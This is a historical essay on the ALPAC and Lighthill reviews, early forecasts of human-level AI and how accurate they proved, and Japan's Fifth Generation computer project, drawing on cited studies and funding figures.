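ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two reasons for funding research on computers and language. An agency could support an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to its mission, or work that clearly promised to save money soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. The committee decided that sponsors had funded machine translation mostly for practical reasons, so it judged the work on that basis. It therefore had to ask whether the government needed more translation, as well as how well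 the machines translated.

The committee found that the government had no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. Around 500 translators were registered as looking for work in Washington, where the employment service had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee also questioned 45 information centres, mostly government-run, that had earlier said a lack of translators limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly repeated the complaint. Seven of these said they lacked authorised posts, and only one said it could not find qualified people.

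In 1953 Bar-Hillel described a severe shortage of people who could translate scientific material accurately. The federal translation office opened four years later and quickly found thousands of specialists willing to work part-time. The need had been real, but it shrank while the research continued. By 1966, ALPAC considered machine translation an attempt to meet "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

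John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, compared the quality of three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read it well each rated 144 sentences from 1 to 9 for how easy they were to understand, without being told which translations came from machines. The students' averages were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every machine translation was clearly worse on average than every human one.

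ALPAC then estimated what an imaginary agency would pay to have 11 million words of Russian translated each year.

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation with human editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
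| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation without editing | Unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

Unedited machine translation saved money only on documents with few readers. It cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, $13.97 less than the $21.60 the federal translation office charged. But Carroll's results implied that people took about twice as long to read machine output. Each reader therefore spent an extra 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, worth 80 cents at a salary of $10 an hour. At that rate, machine translation was cheaper only if a document had 17 readers or fewer. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations. With 175 readers, machine translation would cost over $125 more per 1,000 words than using the federal office.

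That calculation assumes that someone read every copy in full. ALPAC also cited another study, in which people read unedited machine output only 21% more slowly than human translation. On that figure, machine translation would stay cheaper for documents with at most about 80 readers, still well below 175. Readers of the machine output also understood a good deal less, which ALPAC's formula leaves out. The case against the machines of 1966 was therefore fairly strong.

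The most damaging pages of the ALPAC report were perhaps those that compared new machine translations with old ones. The committee printed recent translations of the same Russian article on space biology by four systems. One system translated the word for mice as "meeth", and another translated the word for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed eleven sentences from the earlier Georgetown–IBM experiment, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that these were more readable, which made it look as if ten years of research had made machine translation worse.

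Hutchins (1996) says ALPAC's comparison of four later systems with the 1954 program was perhaps a major flaw in its method. The later systems were attempting unprepared general text, and two of them were still experimental prototypes. The 1954 program, which had made machine translation look easy, only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen. ALPAC did say the early text was "simple, or selected" and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". It also based its conclusion on Carroll's ratings and on costs, neither of which depended on the comparison. But Hutchins is right that the comparison was unfair, and it made more serious work look like a failure.

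### Whether the missed promise ended the funding

Hutchins writes that ALPAC ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, an interest in the subject was "almost shameful". Groups that had never made Dostert's promise also lost money and standing, including some that had disliked his publicity from the start because they thought it was much too early to show results.

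If sponsors had cut funding because the promised date passed, spending should have fallen soon after January 1959. The next table uses ALPAC's records for the two largest funders. The Air Force figures are by fiscal year, and the National Science Foundation figures are by the year grants were awarded, through June 1965.

| Year | Air Force ($ millions) | National Science Foundation ($ millions) |
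|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1957 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1958 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1959 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1961 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1962 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1963 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1964 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1965 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Air Force spending fell after 1960, perhaps partly because of disappointment, but it reached its highest level in 1964, the year the Air Force's translation system became fully operational. National Science Foundation grants more than doubled between 1959 and 1964. Total spending by the sponsors was therefore higher five years after the missed date than when that date passed.

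Some projects had lost their funding before ALPAC reported. Georgetown, where the promise came from, received no funding after 1963. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. The report cannot have caused any of this, although poor results may have. Work continued after the report at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Texas started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

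The researchers who carried on had more modest aims. Josselson (1971), who led the Wayne State project, wrote that the field now generally accepted that fully automatic, high-quality translation was exceedingly difficult, if not impossible. He recommended that people and machines translate together, and suggested a guide to help people read "MTese", the odd English the machines produced.

The promise probably contributed to the loss of funding indirectly. Hutchins thinks that government agencies believed the optimistic forecasts too readily and set up ALPAC when the results were disappointing. In *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, he also argues that many researchers had come to aim for perfect translation without human help. ALPAC could then conclude that the field had failed by its own standard, although few people had studied how to use imperfect translations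 well.

However, ALPAC would have reached much the same verdict if Dostert had said twenty years instead of five, because it would still have found idle translators and machines that cost more than the cheapest human service. The committee suggested that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need. The missed promise may have helped prompt the review, but the lack of need and the high cost better explain the verdict.

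The committee did not want to stop all the research either. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the National Science Foundation had awarded in any year in the table. An official at the National Academy of Sciences had asked for a statement of these needs because of fears that the report, if read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well. People close to ALPAC therefore expected the loss of support for machine translation to spread to a neighbouring field, and tried to prevent it.

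### The $20 million

ALPAC's total for government spending on machine translation "and closely related subjects" was $19.8 million over about a decade. Critics of machine translation often repeat that the government had spent $20 million on it and got very little. ALPAC's total included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for three conferences and about $101,000 for a group in Cambridge, England. It also included nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania, which even then people did not consider directly related to machine translation.

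Hutchins estimates that American research on machine translation actually received about $12 million to $13 million. The four items above come to less than $1.6 million, so most of the difference depends on another claim, that up to two-thirds of the Air Force money may have been spent on developing computer equipment. ALPAC's accounts give only yearly totals for the Air Force, which is not enough to confirm this. The committee warned that other estimates were possible, depending on what one counted. Even Hutchins's lower figure was a large sum for such poor translations, and he agrees with ALPAC's criticism of the spending.

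### The reputation after ALPAC

ALPAC's name came to stand for an official review that destroys a field, much as the Lighthill report's did in British AI after 1973. Eighteen years after the ALPAC report, *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due* (King, 1984) introduced a conference panel on whether it could happen again. In 1989, more than twenty years after the report, a Japanese industry association published a review of machine translation in Japan, where developers had set ambitious targets of their own during the 1980s. The review's title described it as a Japanese view in the light of ALPAC's considerations and recommendations.

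By then companies were using machine translation. One of ALPAC's four samples, the one with the "meeth", came from Computer Concepts, a small company whose founder, Peter Toma, had left the Georgetown project in 1962. Hutchins thinks the sample probably came from a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became one of the best-known translation systems. In the late 1970s Xerox was using SYSTRAN on documents that its staff wrote in deliberately restricted English. A Canadian system called Meteo had succeeded in the mid-1970s by translating only weather forecasts. Both systems did useful work, though neither was the general-purpose translator that newspaper readers had expected in 1954.

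ALPAC had also made a forecast. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and thought quick success very unlikely. This was largely correct for the next few years. The committee did not say that machine translation was impossible, and it printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, saying he was convinced it would one day be practical. But many people took the report as a permanent verdict. In 1996 Hutchins complained that they still cited the failure of machine translation "as an indisputable fact".

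By then much of ALPAC's evidence was out of date. Unedited machine translation had cost $7.63 per 1,000 words, of which $4.09 went to typing the Russian text into the computer. That expense disappeared once authors began to write on computers, and the price of computing also fell enormously. The committee had considered only the US government's need for translations into English, mostly from Russian, so its figures had little relevance to companies that sold products in many languages.

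People were slow to reconsider partly because the pessimists had not given a date. Dostert's five-year forecast could be checked in 1959, but Bar-Hillel's "never" and ALPAC's finding of no "predictable prospect" had no deadline, so there was no particular year when anyone had to re-examine them.

Online services now translate a Russian scientific paper into readable English in seconds, and many people use the result without human editing. Large language models, which learn much about everyday objects from their training text, can also identify the pen in Bar-Hillel's toy box example as a playpen.

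## Early predictions of human-level AI and the funding disputes of the 1970s

John Pierce, who later led the ALPAC review of machine translation, argued with John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, on a panel in 1961. McCarthy told him that his picture of computers was out of date, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine could eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

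Several AI pioneers predicted when machines would match people at almost everything, and those dates passed without it happening. In the 1970s, British funders lost confidence in AI, and the US military attached more conditions to its funding. The failed predictions played a part in Britain, but US military funding seems to have changed mainly for other reasons. Many histories nevertheless attribute a "first AI winter" to the failed predictions.

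### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had already made the chess prediction, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Later writers often date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book. That moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

Muehlhauser, who read many early forecasts in context, thinks people exaggerate Simon's. Simon added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because the surgeon earns more by operating. Simon could therefore expect people to keep some jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do all of them.

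Simon's other forecasts from 1960 support the stronger reading. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes some of them in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Simon wrote that it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He also predicted that more people would then work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives.

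Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant by the mid-1990s.

Minsky probably didn't make the most startling forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach had described seeing Shakey hurry between offices although nobody had ever demonstrated it to him. Darrach also misspelled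 the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no source for that estimate from before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Even so, the *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a missed prediction.

### Good's dates and his warning

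I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, predicted dates more freely than Simon or Minsky did, and he revised his predictions.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In about 20 years, or between 13 and 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that solve the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
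| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | The same machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 estimate assumed that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, which Good thought "odds on". Unusually, he gave a range or a rough probability in three of the four forecasts. All the dates passed, but a forecast of "more likely than not" allows for the possibility that the event won't happen by the date given.

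In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good also argued that the date mattered because a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. He expected that people would no longer need to work. Whether this led "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This was an early case of someone predicting superhuman machines and warning in the same passage that they might kill everyone.

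Good's better-known paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not asking anyone to slow down. In a much-quoted passage, he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

1978 passed without the machine Good had predicted. That counted against his timing but hardly against his warning, which applied whenever a machine became able to improve on its own design.

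### How many researchers were this optimistic

Histories of AI quote the same few people. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He thinks optimists may have been more eager to write down their expectations.

Some prominent people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, wrote in 1963 that most of the work so far was experimental, with little practical application. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers who had dismissed the report, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right.

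In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. So by the time of the funding disputes, only about a quarter of those surveyed expected human-level AI by 1992. Some of the early enthusiasm had already worn off by then, so the survey doesn't show what researchers believed in 1960.

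### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the survey and finished it in July 1972. The council published it the next year with replies from four researchers, and the collection became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

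Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, covered machines that did a particular job, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical.
- C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models that helped biologists and psychologists to understand the brain.
- B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered general work on machines that could see, handle objects, use language or solve puzzles, which was supposed to benefit both automation and brain research.

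Lighthill saw respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research, and thought the work meant to connect them was failing. Without that connection, he argued, AI was not a single field, and each half would do better to join its neighbours in engineering or biology. His main technical criticism was that researchers had overlooked the "combinatorial explosion". A program that looks ten steps ahead, with ten choices at each step, has ten billion sequences to consider. Methods that worked on a table-top world of toy blocks would therefore fail in a larger one.

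Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the B should stand for basic research. He argued that this research had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it.

Missed predictions were part of Lighthill's case. Under the heading "Past disappointments", he wrote that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had once promised, and that the failure of "inflated predictions" had added to their embarrassment. He considered judging the robot-builders only on their achievements, but decided that some comparison with their early hopes was justified because respected scientists were still making wild forecasts. Some had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.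 Lighthill thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these.

This is a clear case of failed predictions making later ones less credible. A funder's adviser said in print that he gave new forecasts less weight because old ones had failed. This was reasonable, since the new forecasts resembled the old ones and he had seen no sign that the forecasters had improved.

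But the predictions were only one reason for the verdict, and perhaps not the main one. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to identify two others. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he was always likely to dislike general research on robots. He had once delayed a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. The council had also steered him beforehand, although it presented the report as independent.

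Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the most important in British AI, had the most to lose. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers used, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the council seems to have worried about costs. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that the group's publicity and light teaching load had made it enemies in other departments. Haigh goes further than Agar's "preliminary steer" and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. The published version cannot settle the question because it leaves out Lighthill's comments on particular British projects.

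Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too fast. Yet Lighthill's map of the field closely resembled one that Michie had drawn for the council in the mid-1960s, with automation on one side, brain research on the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Michie had also helped start a company that sold software from his department, which suggests that he was interested in practical uses.

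The Lighthill report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. By one account, government support survived at only two universities. People who had never promised a thinking machine by 1980 lost funding too. Lighthill disagreed, writing in a 1982 letter that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

Even if nobody had made the inflated predictions, Lighthill would still have disliked general research on robots, and the council would still have faced an expensive request from a laboratory that had enemies. The failed predictions made the council's decision easier to defend. They may also have made it harsher, but the record doesn't show by how much.

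### The case against a first AI winter

Many accounts say that the Lighthill report also frightened American funders, and that AI declined on both sides of the Atlantic from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this general decline never happened. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed decline. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

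Other evidence also suggests that interest in AI grew during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded a national association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books. Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, also list seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977.

In the 1960s over half of all the money spent on AI worldwide reportedly came from ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. The agency gave the money without formal competition and asked for no specific results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from paying for work without a direct military purpose. During the Vietnam War, politicians had come to fear that the military had too much power over university research. The rule covered every field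 the agency supported, including those whose researchers had kept their promises.

Membership figures don't measure funding. A student who joined SIGART for its newsletter counts as much as the head of a laboratory. If total funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978, the amount per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up during the 1970s and dated the field's boom from 1975. His account supports Haigh, but it is one participant's judgement and includes no yearly figures.

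Haigh accepts that researchers at the elite laboratories probably suffered when they lost large grants that had come with few conditions. These researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so later historians could easily have taken their bad years to be the whole field's.

The membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse after the early predicted dates passed. The 1973 law is the stronger evidence on what caused the military changes, because Congress was reacting to the war. Missed promises could still have mattered once the agency had to choose what to keep. Testing this would require comparing the agency's spending on AI with its spending on computer graphics, where early forecasts came true, and Haigh does not make that comparison.

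### What the old forecasts say about newer ones

If early forecasters were badly wrong, later ones may be wrong in the same way. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the date a forecaster thought 50% likely. If a source reported many experts' opinions, he used the median, so a survey of 67 people would count as one prediction, the same as a magazine article.

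The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years away, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). A cynical explanation might be that this is close enough to attract interest but far enough off that the forecaster will have retired before anyone checks. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which the pair could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its expected end, so the data did not support the popular joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death.

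Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than amateurs. Katja Grace found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this conclusion rested on a mistake. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, and they had apparently misread one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Five people, including Good, appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, appeared among the experts.

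Armstrong then divided the forecasts again, by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now looked different, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala, 2016) admitted the error but stood by the wider conclusion that experts predict AI badly. Experts still disagreed with one another, many of their past predictions had failed, and they got almost no feedback to learn from.

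Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 forecasts of human-level AI had already missed their dates, and that these looked much like the newer ones. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so a forecast could have failed by then but could not have succeeded. A 1965 forecast of human-level AI in 2060, for example, would not yet have failed. The failures were bound to be the early forecasts with the nearest dates, and they reveal little about early forecasts with later dates.

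Muehlhauser found another problem in an edited version of the collection, which contained 65 forecasts. About 70% came from three groups: early AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only five came from the early scientists, which is very few to support a law about how AI researchers predict.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests adjusting such forecasts instead of ignoring them. The organization guessed that volunteered public statements put AI less than a decade too early compared with surveys, and that forecasts from especially optimistic groups put it about two decades too early, so a reader would add about two decades to those groups' dates.

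### Caution after the misses

AI researchers became more careful about dates. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades. The collection of forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that older researchers realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality", and that some later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and gave a forecast that would be hard to prove wrong, saying it might take "five to 500 years".

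Embarrassment was probably one cause of this caution. Patrick Winston, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of disappointment. But researchers had also learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, and some may have stopped predicting AI within twenty years because they no longer believed it. There are too few published forecasts to separate these two causes, and the collection may be missing some.

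There is much less evidence that the missed dates made researchers dismiss the danger. Muehlhauser's review cites no one who rejected Good's warning because 1978 had passed. In 1963, before any of the dates that Simon, Minsky or Good named, Shannon already doubted that machines would take over. He wrote that the problem, if people ever had to face it, was "a long way in the future", judging by how little the machines of the time could do.

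## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the collapse of 1980s AI funding

American and British AI researchers had mostly stopped giving dates for their predictions by the late 1970s. In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japanese officials and engineers presented a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand speech and ordinary language. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the work, which it called the Fifth Generation project.

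After ten years, the project had met its speed target but had no products that customers wanted. The ministry still went on to fund a similar programme. In the United States, fear of the Japanese plan had helped release public money for AI, but American support was already shrinking by the end of 1987, more than four years before the Japanese project's deadline.

### What the ministry announced

Engineers had named earlier generations of computers after their parts, from vacuum tubes through transistors to chips. The planners of the fifth generation cared more about what the machines could do. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC, 1982) expected the new computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, with intelligence approaching a human being's. Its committee, which had worked on the plan since 1979, listed translation, question answering, and understanding speech and pictures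 among the basic applications. The committee also hoped the machines would make farming and public services more productive, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population.

The planners chose to build everything on logic programming. A logic programmer enters facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows, whereas an ordinary programmer writes out the steps the computer must take. For example, if the computer has the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, and the facts that Yuki is Ken's mother and Hana is Yuki's mother, it can work out that Hana is Ken's grandmother. The project began with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe, while American AI researchers mostly used LISP.

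The project's planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, counting each application of a rule as one inference. According to the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! (1983), the big computers of the day made no more than 100,000 inferences per second. The project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Even a computer 1,000 times faster could search only three steps further ahead when each step offers ten choices, because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had pointed out. A program can avoid much of this searching if it has enough knowledge to rule out most of the choices, and the Japanese plan also called for very large stores of knowledge.

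### The targets and the results

The most specific targets appear in charts attached to *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo from the Intelligence Community Staff to American intelligence agencies. The charts came from the computer press of 1982 and included ten-year targets for translation and for systems that give expert advice. The table compares these targets with what existed in 1992. Most of the results come from *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that did the research, and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), an evaluation by two Americans, Feigenbaum and Shrobe.

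| | Target | In 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | 150 million |
| Processors | About 1,000 | About 1,000 in total |
| Stored knowledge | Find one item in several seconds among 100 to 1,000 gigabytes | Working database systems, tried on biological data |
| Translation | Several languages, 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators | Not directly part of the project since at least 1987 |
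| Expert advice | At least 10,000 rules and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, with spoken questions | Demonstration systems, such as one for legal reasoning |
| Use | Wide use in the 1990s | Demonstrations only |

The target for processors comes from *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). Kahaner, an American mathematician at the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, relayed an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. Furukawa's speed target matches the one in the American memo from ten years earlier, so nobody had later lowered it to fit the result.

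The machines reached the lower end of the range mainly because they had so many processors. Kahaner's figures imply that each processor managed about 200,000 inferences a second, only twice the speed COMPUTE! gave for a big computer in 1983. Getting hundreds of processors to share one problem was still an achievement, because reasoning problems don't split neatly into equal parts. ICOT reported that some programs ran dozens or hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

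The applications fell much further short. In September 1987 the project's research head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told a machine translation conference that the project "does not directly include machine translation", though he expected it to supply techniques for other people's translation systems (Fuchi 1987, *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*). He reported that a new program had worked out the grammar of a long English sentence in 1.75 seconds, compared with almost two minutes for an earlier one. Analysing grammar is a useful early step in translation, but the tests did not cover meaning. In 1992 ICOT still listed natural language among the fields where it would apply its technology in future.

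According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. By Kahaner's figures, the yearly budget rose from an average of about ¥2.7 billion in the first three years to ¥5.5 billion in the next four and ¥7 billion in the three after that. The planned ten years ended in March 1992. The ministry then added an eleventh year, at about ¥3.6 billion, for evaluation and improvements.

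### Failure or success

*The New York Times* reported on 5 June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close". According to its report, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The planners' approach had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since gone in another direction.

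Foreign computer scientists judged the project more favourably. According to Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), most of them considered its vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Philip Treleaven of University College London acknowledged that some of the estimates for speech had been too ambitious and that critics thought it a mistake to rely only on logic. But his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) called the project a "major success", mainly because of its effect on Japanese software research and on how governments organised research elsewhere.

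These evaluators had ties to the project. Treleaven had been an invited speaker at the 1981 conference, and Tick had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant. Ehud Shapiro, whose programming language had influenced ICOT's, had visited in 1982. They also understood the work far better than a newspaper reporter could. Shapiro (1992) thought ICOT had reached its technical goals but admitted that he and other supporters had hoped for more. They had expected ten years of work to prove that logic programming was the better approach, and they had expected commercial applications to be well on their way.

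Shapiro blamed this partly on the short time left for applications and partly on the fact that ICOT's researchers had developed them in an artificial setting. He thought people who needed the applications should have developed them. The French mathematician J.-L. Lions had raised a similar worry at the 1981 conference. It seemed to him that the planners had not consulted users enough, though he acknowledged that they might have done so without his seeing it.

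In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens warned against judging basic research by the standards of product development. This is fair to the engineers, who could learn a great deal from a machine nobody bought, but it may not be fair to people who believed the announcement, depending on what the planners had led them to expect.

### Whether the goal changed after the miss

The strongest defence of the project came after it ended. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal". They say the main aim was to spend government money on basic research that would benefit the international community, and that the project did so.

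The early documents don't support the word "never". In 1982 JIPDEC wrote that the project would help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "a means of bargaining power". It also expected the new information industries to help Japan meet international competition. The encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* quotes a description by Shapiro that begins "Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry".

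But the project had both aims from the beginning, so Nakamura and Shibuya did not invent the international one. JIPDEC had included it too, and Shapiro's 1982 report mentioned plans for original research whose results would be open to other countries. By 1996 the project's defenders still claimed the aim it had met but denied the other. A later Japanese account, the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, is more balanced, mentioning both Japan's wish to develop as a technologically advanced nation and its wish to contribute abroad.

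The planned applications changed more. In 1982 the project had a ten-year target for translation, but by 1987 translation was no longer part of it. Furukawa's 1993 list of the original goals includes the number of processors and the speed but omits translation and speech. Someone who read only that list would conclude that the project had met almost all its goals.

The timing counts in the project's favour, though. Fuchi described the narrower goal in public about five years before the deadline, when he did not yet have a missed target to explain. ICOT's policy was to plan each stage in detail only after seeing the previous stage's results. Work on the large electronic dictionaries that translation would need had also moved to a separate national project. This looks like an ordinary change of plan, but anyone who had relied on the 1982 target for translation could reasonably count it as missed.

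### Money and trust in Japan

Yuji Yamadori, a JIPDEC official, wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent", and the ministry continued to fund the work. A two-year follow-on began in April 1993 to adapt ICOT's software to ordinary computers, because the larger programs ran only on the project's special machines. *News on FGCS Technology and related activities* (1997) shows that AITEC, a successor institute, was still promoting the technology that year.

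The ministry also started a larger programme, Real World Computing. A founding committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992 to discuss the next ten years of research, according to Hwang (황, 1992) in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a South Korean assessment of the Fifth Generation. The conference marking the end of the old project opened later, on 1 June. *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the successor's funding at a similar level.

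After reading the documents for Real World Computing, Treleaven wrote that the Fifth Generation plan would be almost identical to them if "logic" were replaced with "neural networks". Logic programming lost its place, but the ministry kept running ten-year computing projects. An official who ended them would also have had to admit that the last one had been a mistake, which may be part of why nobody did.

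The project lost more trust than funding. Fuchi complained that critics who had called it reckless ten years earlier were now attacking it, in Japan and abroad, "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The Japanese computer manufacturers, which owned ICOT and lent it their engineers, were also disenchanted. Feigenbaum and Shrobe attribute the manufacturers' disenchantment to the lack of useful applications and the choice of Prolog, which few of their customers used.

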